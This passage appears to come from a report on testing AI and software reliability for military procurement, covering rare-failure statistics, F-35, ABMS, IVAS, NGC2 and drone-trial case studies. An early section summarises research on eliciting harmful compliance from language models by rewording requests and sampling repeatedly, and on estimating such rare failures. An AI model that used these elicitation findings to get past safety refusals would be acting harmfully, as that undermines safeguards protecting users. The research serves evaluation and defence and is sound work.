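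Language models have the same problem with prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested, and estimated how often several small models would comply. Rewording a request could change the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated one in a million chance of complying with the original wording of a question about spreading xenophobia, and a 19% chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Asking a question 1,000 times in one wording therefore tells a tester a lot about that wording but very little about how the model handles the topic.

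The opposite mistake is to ask many questions only once each. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they sampled one answer per request, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. It also did worse relative to Qwen2.5-7B as the number of samples increased.

Vendors that combine systems may also assume that the systems fail independently. A vendor might run three separately written programs and act on the majority's answer, so that one program's mistake does no harm. Butler and Finelli calculated the failure rate of such a combination if each program ran every second and failed once in a million runs. If the programs failed independently, the combination would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in an hour could be as high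 as about 1%. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two AI detectors trained on similar photographs could easily miss the same things, so a buyer should test the combination directly.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some reliability requirements are too strict for any demonstration to verify. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Growth models don't solve the problem. If the straight line in the debugging example continued, the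 program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

The exception is software that rarely makes decisions but runs quickly in tests. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. Some planning tools might come close, but someone must still judge whether each answer was right, which can take far longer than producing it. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that testers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" reliability claims.

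Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driving. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because that precision requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

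Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so around four million injury-free miles would support a claim about injuries. A military buyer can similarly count frequent warning signs, such as the software marking a friendly vehicle as hostile before an operator corrects it. The buyer then has to assume that disasters become rarer as the warning signs do. If the two have different causes, fewer warning signs are weak evidence of fewer disasters.

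These limits apply to claims based on test results alone. An engineer may have other grounds for confidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the code or a mechanical lock that stops a weapon from firing. Most procurement decisions also set far less demanding requirements. A buyer who can accept one failed reconnaissance flight in 100 needs 299 trials without a failure, which is expensive but possible.

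### Estimating rare failures of language models

Testers can run a language model thousands of times overnight, and they can often see the probability of each word it might produce. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that some questions come closer than others to causing a failure. They estimate the probability p that each test question produces a harmful answer and convert it to a score of −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, then extend a straight line through them to the larger number of questions expected in service. The method assumes that real users' questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that the line stays straight.

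In the main tests, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. A forecast for 90,000 questions based on 900 was that close 86% of the time. It was too low in about a third of cases. Such forecasts are useful for telling a one-in-a-thousand danger from a one-in-a-million danger, but they are much too coarse for deciding whether a system meets a 0.5% limit.

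Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. For all eleven models, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They show that such underestimates occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts in service will include about 100. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict these failures if the model behaves differently on the rare prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The vendor would have to do this training, and the buyer would need to test the retrained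 model again.

Another approach, importance sampling, is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original would, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The technique matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful.

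*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies a model before and after it was trained to write more secure code. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure from either version, so counting failures could not show whether the training had helped. The paper's method reverses the effect of the training, and continues past the original model, until failures are common enough to count. It then estimates how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back. With about 1,000 judged attempts and some unjudged ones, its estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

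The worst errors on the harder coding tasks were an estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling did better on some tasks, but its estimate was more than 70 times too low on one where the altered model didn't produce the original's kind of failure. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) gave an example of how a related method could go wrong. Suppose a model rarely insults people and usually says "buffoon" when it does, but altering it makes only "numbskull" more likely. The tester will see plenty of insults and still underestimate how often the original model insults people.

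Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure. All these methods still depend on the tester choosing the right failure to look for and the right prompts. The evidence for Reichherzer and colleagues' method also comes from a single small model writing short pieces of code, so a buyer should check any estimate against direct counts at a failure rate high enough to measure.

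### What a small demonstration establishes

Supporters of short cycles can object that demonstrations are meant to show that something can be done at all, not to measure a failure rate. This is a fair defence of small demonstrations, and the same arithmetic shows how much they establish. One success in one trial rules out success rates below 5%. Five successes in a row rule out rates below 55%, so the buyer can conclude that the system works more often than not under those conditions. If officials doubted that four drones from different makers could fly together without a radio link, a few successful flights would be enough to show that they can.

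Small demonstrations are also useful for exposing exaggerated claims and for telling good systems from poor ones. If a vendor promises 99% reliability and its system fails twice in 20 trials, the buyer has strong reason to doubt the claim, because a system that reliable would fail at least twice less than 2% of the time. With ten trials each, a system that works 90% of the time will outscore one that works half the time in about 97% of comparisons. But with 20 trials each, a system that works 99% of the time will outscore one that works 95% of the time in only 57% of comparisons. They will tie in 36%, and the worse system will win the other 7%, even though it fails five times as often.

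A well-run demonstration with a handful of trials can therefore justify paying for the next stage, dropping a vendor that fell far short of its promises, or giving a few copies to a unit that can watch them closely and tolerate failures. It can't justify a large order. If the army buys 60,000 single-use drones after 20 flights without a failure, those flights don't rule out more than 8,000 failures among the drones it bought.

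The danger is that officials will use evidence gathered for the small decision to make the large one. The National Research Council found that the perceived urgency of getting new technology to troops often led the department to field systems that had not demonstrated adequate reliability. Prototype agreements that lead straight to production contracts make this easier. Before the demonstration, the buyer should write down the decision that will follow and the highest acceptable failure rate. Dividing three by that rate gives the number of trials the system must complete without a failure. If the limit is one failure in 200 missions, the system needs about 600 trials. A company can't fly that many for an audience in a week, but several units using the same unchanged version under supervision could do it in a few months, if they record every flight.

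## What defence programmes run in short cycles delivered

Four American military programmes have worked in short cycles long enough for outside testers or auditors to check the results. They cover software for the F-35 fighter, a network for directing air battles, a headset for infantry and a command system for Army divisions. Many of the findings come from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Most of the technology isn't AI, so the programmes are better evidence about schedules than about how AI systems fail.

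### F-35 software every six months

After the F-35's main development phase ended in April 2018, the Pentagon's programme office and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, switched to delivering new software every six months. Each release was meant to fix faults and add something useful. In a little over two years, pilots got a system that steers the aircraft away from the ground, a video feed that the Marine Corps wanted, some radar updates and a new type of guided bomb. Other planned features were delayed to later releases.

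In its annual report for fiscal 2020, DOT&E concluded that the process was "not working". New software often made the aircraft's systems less stable or damaged functions that had worked before. The programme had 871 known faults that October. The total had barely changed since 2018, because testers kept finding new faults while engineers fixed old ones.

One release, 30R04, was supposed to take six months and four test versions, but it took about 13 months and 12 versions. The programme sent a version to combat units after the first six months, and the units found several problems. Engineers fixed 19 deficiencies and 37 other reported anomalies, but after the corrected release reached squadrons in July 2020, operational testers found eight more faults, two of them in the most serious category. The engineers averaged almost one version a month, faster than the planned one every six weeks,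 but each version needed so much repair that the finished release came seven months late.

Combat units found faults that the programme had missed, partly because of a gap in the testing. The six-month test window covered the aircraft's own software. Mission data, maintenance software and training simulators were often unfinished by then, so the programme added them afterwards and sent out the complete package with little or no testing. DOT&E wanted to test the whole package first, but the delivery schedule left too little time.

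| Release | Planned cycle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30R03 | 6 months | Gave two of the three F-35 models the ground-avoidance system |
| 30R04 | 6 months | Took about 13 months and 12 test versions |
| 30R05 | 6 months | Never reached squadrons, because of unresolved faults |
| 30R06 and 30R07 | 6 months | Went through operational tests between April 2021 and June 2022 |
| 30R08 | 12 months | Still undelivered after more than two years of developmental testing |

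DOT&E (2024) later judged that trying to deliver every six months had delayed new capabilities relative to the programme's original schedule. That schedule was only a plan, and a slower programme might have missed it too, so the comparison is weaker than it sounds. The office put most of the blame on a shortage of laboratories and test aircraft, and on development processes that couldn't keep up. The programme had expected simulation to replace many test flights but added no significant simulators, so its engineers had to find faults in flight, fix them and fly again.

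The programme doubled the cycle to 12 months when flight tests of 30R08 began in December 2021. This should have helped if the six-month interval was the main problem, but 30R08 also created new faults in functions that already worked. Operational testers stopped testing it in February 2024 because of two critical faults and general instability, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2024. The effect of the longer cycle is hard to isolate, though, because engineers were by then also writing software for Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a new set of onboard computers and displays.

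Jets with the new hardware were due from July 2023, but the military refused to accept them for a year because the software didn't work properly on that hardware. It then accepted them with a cut-down version of the software that lacked combat functions available on older jets. The programme office and Lockheed Martin saw some progress on testing and readiness in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*.

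The results were less encouraging a year later. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, said that software upgrades had "stagnated" and had brought no new combat capability that year, according to Bloomberg News' *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). The TR-3 software was "predominately unusable" for most of the year. None of the TR-3 jets that the military had received by September 2025 was ready for combat, according to The Aviationist (2026), an aviation news site.

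The F-35 programme fixed its delivery dates without the means to test that fast, and it both skipped some testing and missed dates. If a full test of the complete package takes nine months, a programme on a six-month cycle has to do one or the other. A buyer can find out how long a full test takes before choosing the delivery interval.

### The Air Force's battle network

In 2019 the Air Force announced a new plan to replace two ageing types of radar aircraft with the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a network to connect sensors and weapons across all the military services. It planned to split the work into four- to six-month efforts, with prototypes and demonstrations, so that contractors had to compete more often. Whatever worked would go to users, and the Air Force could easily drop the rest.

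GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) found that the Air Force started this work without firm requirements, a plan for getting the technology ready, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the result. Officials had listed 28 areas of development but hadn't fully defined them. The description of cloudONE, a data-storage project, didn't specify how much data it had to hold or how many users it had to support.

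Another of the 28, gatewayONE, was meant to let different aircraft and other platforms communicate through government-owned equipment. The Air Force awarded about $8 million in contracts and held a demonstration during a military exercise in December 2019. Some data got across, but GAO found that the exercise didn't directly address gatewayONE's purpose. Air Force officials said the early efforts were meant to prove that the new way of working was feasible, not to produce specific parts of the network. That is a legitimate purpose, but it is hard to see how a demonstration could fail if nobody has written down what the system must do.

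By January 2023 the Air Force had not delivered any ABMS capability to users, according to GAO's *Battle Management* (2023). But engineers were building on the 2019 exercise to develop a link between F-35s, tanker aircraft and command posts on the ground, with prototypes due in fiscal 2024. They had dropped the F-22 from this first version, partly because the Air Force expected to rely less on that fighter.

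Cloud-Based Command and Control, the part of ABMS that combines air-defence data for American and Canadian commanders, has had quarterly releases since June 2023. Operational testers observed the first five and had a say in how the programme tested them. They planned a formal operational assessment of the sixth but postponed it because the software was immature, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*. After more than a year of quarterly releases, the software was still not ready for a realistic test. The testers noticed this before holding the test, which is a good argument for involving them early.

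The short cycle is only one possible reason for the slow progress. The scope of ABMS grew from replacing one type of aircraft to connecting all the services, and its leadership passed from a chief architect to a rapid-development office in 2020 and then to a new executive office in 2022. The task is also very hard. GAO lists three earlier projects with related aims that the Pentagon ran more conventionally. The Pentagon cancelled two of them, an Army network of vehicles and a satellite system, and cut back the third, a family of radios.

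### The Army's headset

Microsoft developed the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that displays maps, thermal images and other information in a soldier's line of sight. The Army planned five increments, each with a field trial by soldiers, and held smaller user sessions in between. The Army wanted to tie the programme's success directly to whether soldiers accepted the headset.

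After the trials, the Army surveyed the soldiers and used their answers to change the design. But it never decided what level of approval would be good enough, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use.

The Army replied that this figure was the ceiling of a ten-year contract and included possible sales to other services and foreign buyers. It also argued that soldiers' opinions depend on tiredness, weather and familiarity with their old equipment, and that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. It said other performance measures would decide whether the headset was ready for operational testing. These are good reasons not to rely on a survey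 alone, but they don't justify having no minimum. The inspector general answered that each programme could set a threshold to suit its product.

The Pentagon had already approved the purchase of up to 10,000 headsets before the audit. It gave approval in December 2020, after the third trial, on condition that the Army fixed the known problems. After further trials in April and July 2021, the Army postponed the main operational demonstration from September 2021 until May 2022 to correct deficiencies.

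DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from its report for fiscal 2022, describes the demonstration at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, where an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. The soldiers also used both sets of equipment on three live-fire ranges, by day and at night. They shot individually from a fixed position on the first range, moved in pairs on the second and moved as squads on the third. This was a much better test than a survey because it compared the soldiers' performance with the headset to their performance with their usual equipment. Its main weaknesses were that it included only three missions and that the soldiers had far more experience with their usual equipment.

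The company was more successful on its missions with the old equipment than with the headset. On the firing range for pairs, soldiers wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, headaches, nausea or neck strain. They also complained that the headset was cumbersome, worked badly in low light and made it hard to tell friend from foe. The average time between breakdowns that stopped the system had met its target in a trial that March but was worse in the demonstration.

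Microsoft's changes before the March trial had focused on the quality of the display. The improvement varied between headsets, and soldiers were no happier with the sensors or with their ability to spot the enemy. DOT&E had recommended a better display, along with better low-light sensors and a wider field of vision, so Microsoft's focus on the most visible part of its product is weak evidence that it was trying to impress its audience.

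The Army responded to the demonstration with a new plan to improve the reliability of 5,000 headsets, put a better low-light sensor in another 5,000 and have a new design, version 1.2, within 24 months. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal 2023 states that the office could not formally rate the headset's effectiveness from the 2022 results, because the version soldiers tried did not represent the eventual production model.

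The Army never received the production model. It has put almost 10,000 headsets in storage and will not issue any of them, according to GAO. It held no operational test of the version with the better sensor and gave up on producing version 1.2. In April 2025 it approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a defence technology company, and it has since moved to a new design effort. The purchase phase cost about $1.3 billion, judging by GAO's figures for software spending in that phase, which it reports as both a sum and a percentage of the total.

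Soldiers reported the headset's main problems well before the 2022 demonstration, so frequent trials did not hide them. The Army kept buying anyway, and it had no threshold that would have forced it to stop. Some of the problems may have been too hard to solve on any schedule, since adding sensors and computing power tends to put more weight on a soldier's head. The cautious first purchase limited the waste to about 8% of the 121,500 headsets the Army had planned to buy.

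### Monthly tests of an Army command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which includes some AI tools, is meant to give Army commanders a shared picture of the battlefield on equipment they can move quickly. Anduril and Lockheed Martin are developing rival versions of the software, and the Army is trying them in different divisions. The 4th Infantry Division, which has Anduril's version, planned monthly tests called Ivy Sting from August 2025 to March 2026.

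In September 2025, an Army technology official warned in an internal memo that Anduril's prototype posed a "very high risk" to security. Reuters reported the next month that the Army could not control which users saw which data, track what they did or confirm that the software was safe. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the review was part of the Army's process for finding and reducing such vulnerabilities. Security gaps can reasonably be expected in an early prototype, but they are also good examples of hidden failure modes, because a commander at a demonstration sees the same map whether or not someone without permission can open it too.

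GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) gives a mostly favourable account of the Army's approach, which was to hold repeated trials with soldiers and update its requirements as it learned. The benefit is clearest in an earlier project, Command and Control Fix, which assembled mostly commercial equipment for several divisions. Frequent trials in 2024 and 2025 exposed weaknesses in robustness because soldiers took the equipment into difficult terrain. The Army then recommended strengthening and waterproofing the kits to work better in mud, mountains and dense forest. It also added equipment when it found that units needed more ways to communicate.

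The evidence on NGC2's robustness is thinner. Army evaluators who watched the Ivy Sting test of January and February 2026 judged the communications links "resilient and effective", but noted that the event had not stressed them to their full capacity. They expected later events to concentrate on poor or missing connections and to examine the system's vulnerabilities. Critics of monthly demonstrations would predict this order, with features first and difficult conditions later, but engineers often choose it too because there is little point in jamming a network that doesn't yet work. The buyer's concern should be whether the difficult tests happen before it places large orders.

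The Army did plan a bigger event under combat-like conditions, Project Convergence Capstone 6, for the summer of 2026. GAO's review, published that August, lists the event without giving results. The Army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and GAO's main criticisms are that it has no schedule showing which units will get the system after fiscal 2027 and no estimate of the total cost. Equipping the 4th Division costs over $1 billion, so at that price 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion. Army officials preferred to wait for the trial results before making a long-term estimate, but the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce a schedule and an early estimate, and to revise both as the work continues.

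### Rapid prototyping with unready technology

GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, the five-year route for prototypes and nearly finished products, began with immature technology. Another 11 began without identifying which technologies were critical. One of these, the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle programme, identified them seven years after joining the route. Of the eight programmes in GAO's technology analysis that are still on the route, seven depend on technology that needs more development.

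GAO usually counts a technology as mature once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The F-15EX fighter entered the route with mature technology and reached full production within five years. Replacing the B-52 bomber's engines will take 14 years from the programme's start on the route to its first usable aircraft. Maturity plausibly explains the difference, but these two cases can't prove it. The F-15EX is also the latest version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so its engineers had less to discover.

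Not all 40 programmes test short demonstration cycles. Many follow the older sequence in less time, and a five-year deadline is very different from a monthly demonstration. Of the 23 that GAO examined this year, 14 had no plan for a minimum viable product, a first version just complete enough to use and build on. The programmes' record is evidence against promising fast results from unready technology, whatever the interval between demonstrations.

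### Where fast work succeeded and slow work failed

GAO doesn't recommend going back to slower methods. It studied 14 companies with strong records in product development and found that they work in rapid cycles of design, testing and revision. Their engineers show users what they have made and change the requirements as they learn. They leave unready technology out of the first version and test a complete prototype with users in realistic conditions before settling the design. The Pentagon's software pathway similarly puts developers, users and operational testers on the same small teams.

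The Pentagon has adopted some of these habits more than others. Of 48 weapons programmes that GAO reviewed, 45 collected feedback from users or planned to, but only 13 had or planned formal agreements to keep users involved throughout development. The difference matters because a programme can collect feedback without acting on it. The Army collected plenty on the headset and still failed to fix what soldiers complained about. GAO chose the companies it studied partly for their awards and financial success, so it can't tell how many unsuccessful companies worked in the same way.

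The best-known military success is a tool for planning aerial refuelling. In 2016, planners at the American air operations centre in Qatar used a whiteboard to match tankers with the aircraft that needed fuel. A small team of military and commercial programmers worked alongside them and had a first version in use within about four months. By the Air Force's own account, better plans saved hundreds of thousands of pounds of fuel a week. The project grew into Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit. In 2017, the Air Force cancelled a much larger conventional programme to modernise its operations centres after long delays and rising costs.

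This is good evidence that a short cycle can deliver something useful, but the task suited it unusually well. The users were in the room, the old method was easy to improve on, and an experienced planner could spot a bad schedule before any aircraft took off. Software that must recognise targets through smoke offers none of these advantages. The fuel savings also come from normal use, so they don't show how the tool would cope with corrupted data or a cyberattack.

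Programmes with longer cycles have failed too, often at greater expense. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had warned in 2019 that the list of problems was growing because the programme neglected users' feedback. The Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle programme, after over seven years of work. The Navy cut its new class of frigate from 20 ships to two after years of design changes.

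A long schedule does not guarantee early or careful testing either. The Navy will finish the initial operational tests of its newest type of aircraft carrier more than ten years after it received the first ship, and any design faults they uncover may require changes to ships already in service. A software fault also ruined a February 2025 flight test of a new Navy missile whose developers did not use modern short-cycle methods. The programme office blamed a lack of rigour in the contractor's software development and testing, but the office had not tracked measures that might have revealed the problem sooner.

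### What the cases can show about cause

This evidence is not a fair sample. DOT&E and GAO concentrate on large, expensive programmes, and part of their job is to find fault with them, while successful teams publicise their own results. A count of successes and failures would therefore reflect who wrote the reports more than how well short cycles work. There may also be less evidence in future, because Hegseth has cut DOT&E's staff.

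No programme had a counterpart that did the same work on a longer cycle. The F-35 offers the closest comparison, because its programme office changed the interval partway through and the instability continued. This suggests that the six-month cycle wasn't the only cause. It doesn't show that the interval was harmless, because the new hardware arrived at about the same time and the shortage of test equipment remained.

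The critics' theory also depends on vendors competing for the next payment, and most of these vendors were not. Lockheed Martin had no rival that could take over the F-35's software after one bad release, and Microsoft was the headset's only prime contractor for most of the programme. The Air Force wanted frequent competition for ABMS, but the programme's problems began with its lack of requirements. NGC2 has two vendors, but they work with different divisions and partly different equipment. These cases are weak evidence of how a company would behave if it could lose its funding after any monthly demonstration. The Pentagon's drone trials, in which many vendors compete for orders, are closer to that situation.

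None of the public reports on these programmes compares the same version of a system both on its demonstrated task and in changed conditions, so they can't test the theory directly. The headset became less reliable between the March trial and the June demonstration, which fits the critics' prediction, but this is only one comparison, and Microsoft had changed the headset in between.

The cases provide more evidence on whether evaluators miss faults. On the F-35, combat units found problems that earlier tests had missed, because nobody had properly tested the complete package. But soldiers and testers found the headset's faults, and the ABMS testers recognised that the software wasn't ready. The Army knew about the headset's faults for at least a year and still bought thousands of headsets, contrary to critics' frequent assumption that a buyer who learns of a weakness in a short cycle will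 act on it.

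## Reading the results of a repeated competition: the Pentagon's drone trials

The Drone Dominance Program is a $1.1 billion Pentagon competition for small attack drones that fly into their targets and explode. Companies enter a round of trials about every six months, and those that do best receive orders, so a vendor can lose its next order after one poor round. Soldiers fly most of these drones by watching video from the onboard camera, although some models can steer themselves into a target the soldier has picked. The results are therefore more informative about incentives and test design than about AI itself.

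### What the first round scored

The first round took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The Pentagon invited 25 vendors based on written applications, though later lists include 26. DroneXL, a drone news site, noticed that the eventual winner, the British company Skycutter, was missing from the published list of entrants.

Operators from the Army, the Marine Corps and special forces had two hours to learn each drone. They then tried to hit a stationary target up to 10 km away and targets in an urban area. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, the score out of 100 combined performance on these two missions with the operators' ratings and an estimate of how many drones the company could produce. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* quotes the programme's scoring page, where officials explained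 that a capable drone could score below a weaker one that was easier to fly. They warned that the leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry".

The score did not cover jamming. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* places the long-range mission "in a non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the round explicitly excluded resistance to anti-drone defences. The Pentagon had already flown prototypes against jammers in Alaska in 2025, so it knew about the problem and chose to postpone it.

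The round included one accidental test of radio links. In *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Zoldi reports that Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said the range's pine trees weakened the signals. This probably helped Skycutter, whose drone trails a fibre-optic cable and doesn't need a radio. Metz said that the urban missions ran by day and night, but Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the round did not test night operations.

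### Small gaps and large orders

Eleven vendors won orders. Skycutter scored 99.3, almost 12 points ahead of Neros, a Californian start-up, while the bottom six all scored between 70 and 72.9. The vendors flew about 800 sorties, or roughly 31 per design. Even a design that completed 31 independent flights without a failure could have a failure rate of up to 9%. Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators added noise to the results. Skycutter's lead over Neros probably reflects a real difference under those conditions, but gaps of a few tenths almost certainly don't.

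The Pentagon nevertheless set the size of each order by rank. Skycutter finished 11.8 points ahead of Neros but could receive only 100 more drones, up to 2,500 compared with 2,400. Nokturnal AI scored 70.3 and was due 1,840 drones, while Ascent AeroSystems scored 70.1 and was due 1,600. That 0.2-point gap was worth 240 drones, or up to $1.2 million at the maximum price of $5,000 each. The last vendor on the leaderboard, Farage Precision, scored exactly 70 and was due about 1,500 drones, while the vendor just below it got none. A company near the cut-off had good reason to pursue any small gain, including the bonus points for an optional strike with a live warhead.

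Metz said operators' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure. This suggests the operators could recognise a drone that flew well, but it doesn't show that they could predict how the drone would perform under jamming, since they hadn't seen it jammed.

### What changed in the second round

In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifier in Michigan, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The vendors used their own pilots and paid their own costs. Nineteen companies with 23 designs went on to the main trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer, where military operators flew the drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes the conditions that officials announced beforehand, most of which differed from those at Fort Benning.

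| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| How vendors reached the trials | Written application | Flying qualifier |
| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operators' training | Two hours | Four days |
| Long-range mission | Up to 10 km | Up to 20 km |
| Targets | Stationary | Stationary and moving |
| Jamming | None | Continuous |
| Missions for each design | Long-range and urban | Either one, in separate contests |

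Harper reports that, according to officials, all 11 platforms tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10 km. Some of this large apparent improvement over six months would have occurred even if no engineer had improved anything.

The main reason is the qualifier, which kept 23 of the 79 designs, or 29%. If the Pentagon had held a qualifier before the first round and admitted only the 24% of drones that could reach 10 km, the success rate at Fort Benning would have been 100% with the same drones. Selection explains the extra 5 km less easily, but some of the earlier drones could probably have flown further if the mission had required it. Skycutter's, for example, had 20 km of cable. Separate contests also kept drones built for fighting inside buildings from lowering the long-range average, and the operators had far more practice.

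The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Officials probably counted designs in both rounds, since six out of 25 vendors is exactly 24%. But if the 24% refers to individual aircraft, and a design "made it" in the second round when any one of its aircraft did, the comparison is misleading. A design with a 24% chance on each flight would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten flights.

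Other changes made the second round harder, above all the jamming. If the jamming was strong, reaching 15 km was a greater achievement than the percentages suggest. Officials haven't said how strong it was, how often the drones hit their targets or how many reached 20 km. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that Leo Burkardt, an Army officer responsible for the programme's testing, warned that limits on radio emissions make realistic jamming difficult at American test ranges. Perennial Autonomy, one of the winners, says in its own press release that its drones worked "under heavily contested conditions".

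The Pentagon could have measured the improvement directly by flying some unchanged first-round drones at Fort Carson. Neros had delivered 2,400 of them by early July. If the same operators had flown 20 of those and 20 of the new model against the same jammers, the results would have shown how much the company's engineers had improved the drone since February. They would also have shown how well the drones that units already owned withstood jamming.

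### Who rose and who fell

The second round had separate leaderboards for long-range "deep strike" and "close quarters battle", with five places on each. The table tracks the first round's winners.

| Vendor | First-round score | Second-round result |
|---|---|---|
| Skycutter | 99.3 | 4th in deep strike, unplaced in close quarters |
| Neros | 87.5 | 3rd in deep strike, 1st in close quarters |
| Napatree | 80.3 | 1st in deep strike, as Perennial Autonomy |
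| ModalAI | 77.7 | 5th in close quarters |
| Auterion | 77.0 | Unplaced |
| Ukrainian Defense Drones | 72.9 | Unplaced |
| Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 | Unplaced in both |
| Nokturnal AI | 70.3 | Unplaced, as Renegade UXS |
| Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 | Did not reach the main trials |
| Ascent AeroSystems | 70.1 | Unplaced |
| Farage Precision | 70.0 | Did not reach the main trials |

Two vendors appear under new names. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, Perennial and Renegade were probably entering the drones that Napatree and Nokturnal had flown in the first round.

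The top four from the first round all placed again, and none of the other seven did. If the four places had gone to the 11 vendors at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 330. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern is easier to spot afterwards than to predict, but the first leaderboard does seem to have identified some vendors that still did well under harder conditions.

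The first round was much worse at separating winners from losers near the cut-off. Five vendors that had won nothing in that round reached the main trials of the second, and three of them placed: Swarm Defense in deep strike, and XTEND and Vector in close quarters. The remaining two places went to newcomers, Hyperscale and ORQA. After the first round, the Pentagon had given orders to seven vendors that didn't place in the second and turned away three that did.

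Vector rose partly because the format changed. It was among the nine best vendors on the first round's urban mission but missed the combined leaderboard. When the Pentagon scored close-quarters fighting separately, Vector came fourth. Its drone may also have improved, but the ranks alone aren't enough to tell.

Skycutter's fall in rank is harder to explain. Jamming should have helped a drone controlled through a cable, and Inside Unmanned Systems had said it might. But a 20 km mission would use the whole cable, and rivals had added software that can guide a drone to its target after it loses contact with the operator. Reports of the second round give ranks but not scores, so Skycutter may have performed as well as before against better competitors.

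A ban on Chinese motors and batteries could also have changed the rankings. According to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win*, most of the start-ups in contention failed in August to produce drones without Chinese parts. If a vendor had to replace its motors in midsummer, its drones might well have flown worse for a while, even with a sound design.

### What arrived

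The first-round contracts required vendors to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest about two months later. By 25 August, more than five months after the results, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 on order, or 60%, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Only Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon had finished. The magazine blames the delays on a shortage of non-Chinese motors, batteries, chips and other parts.

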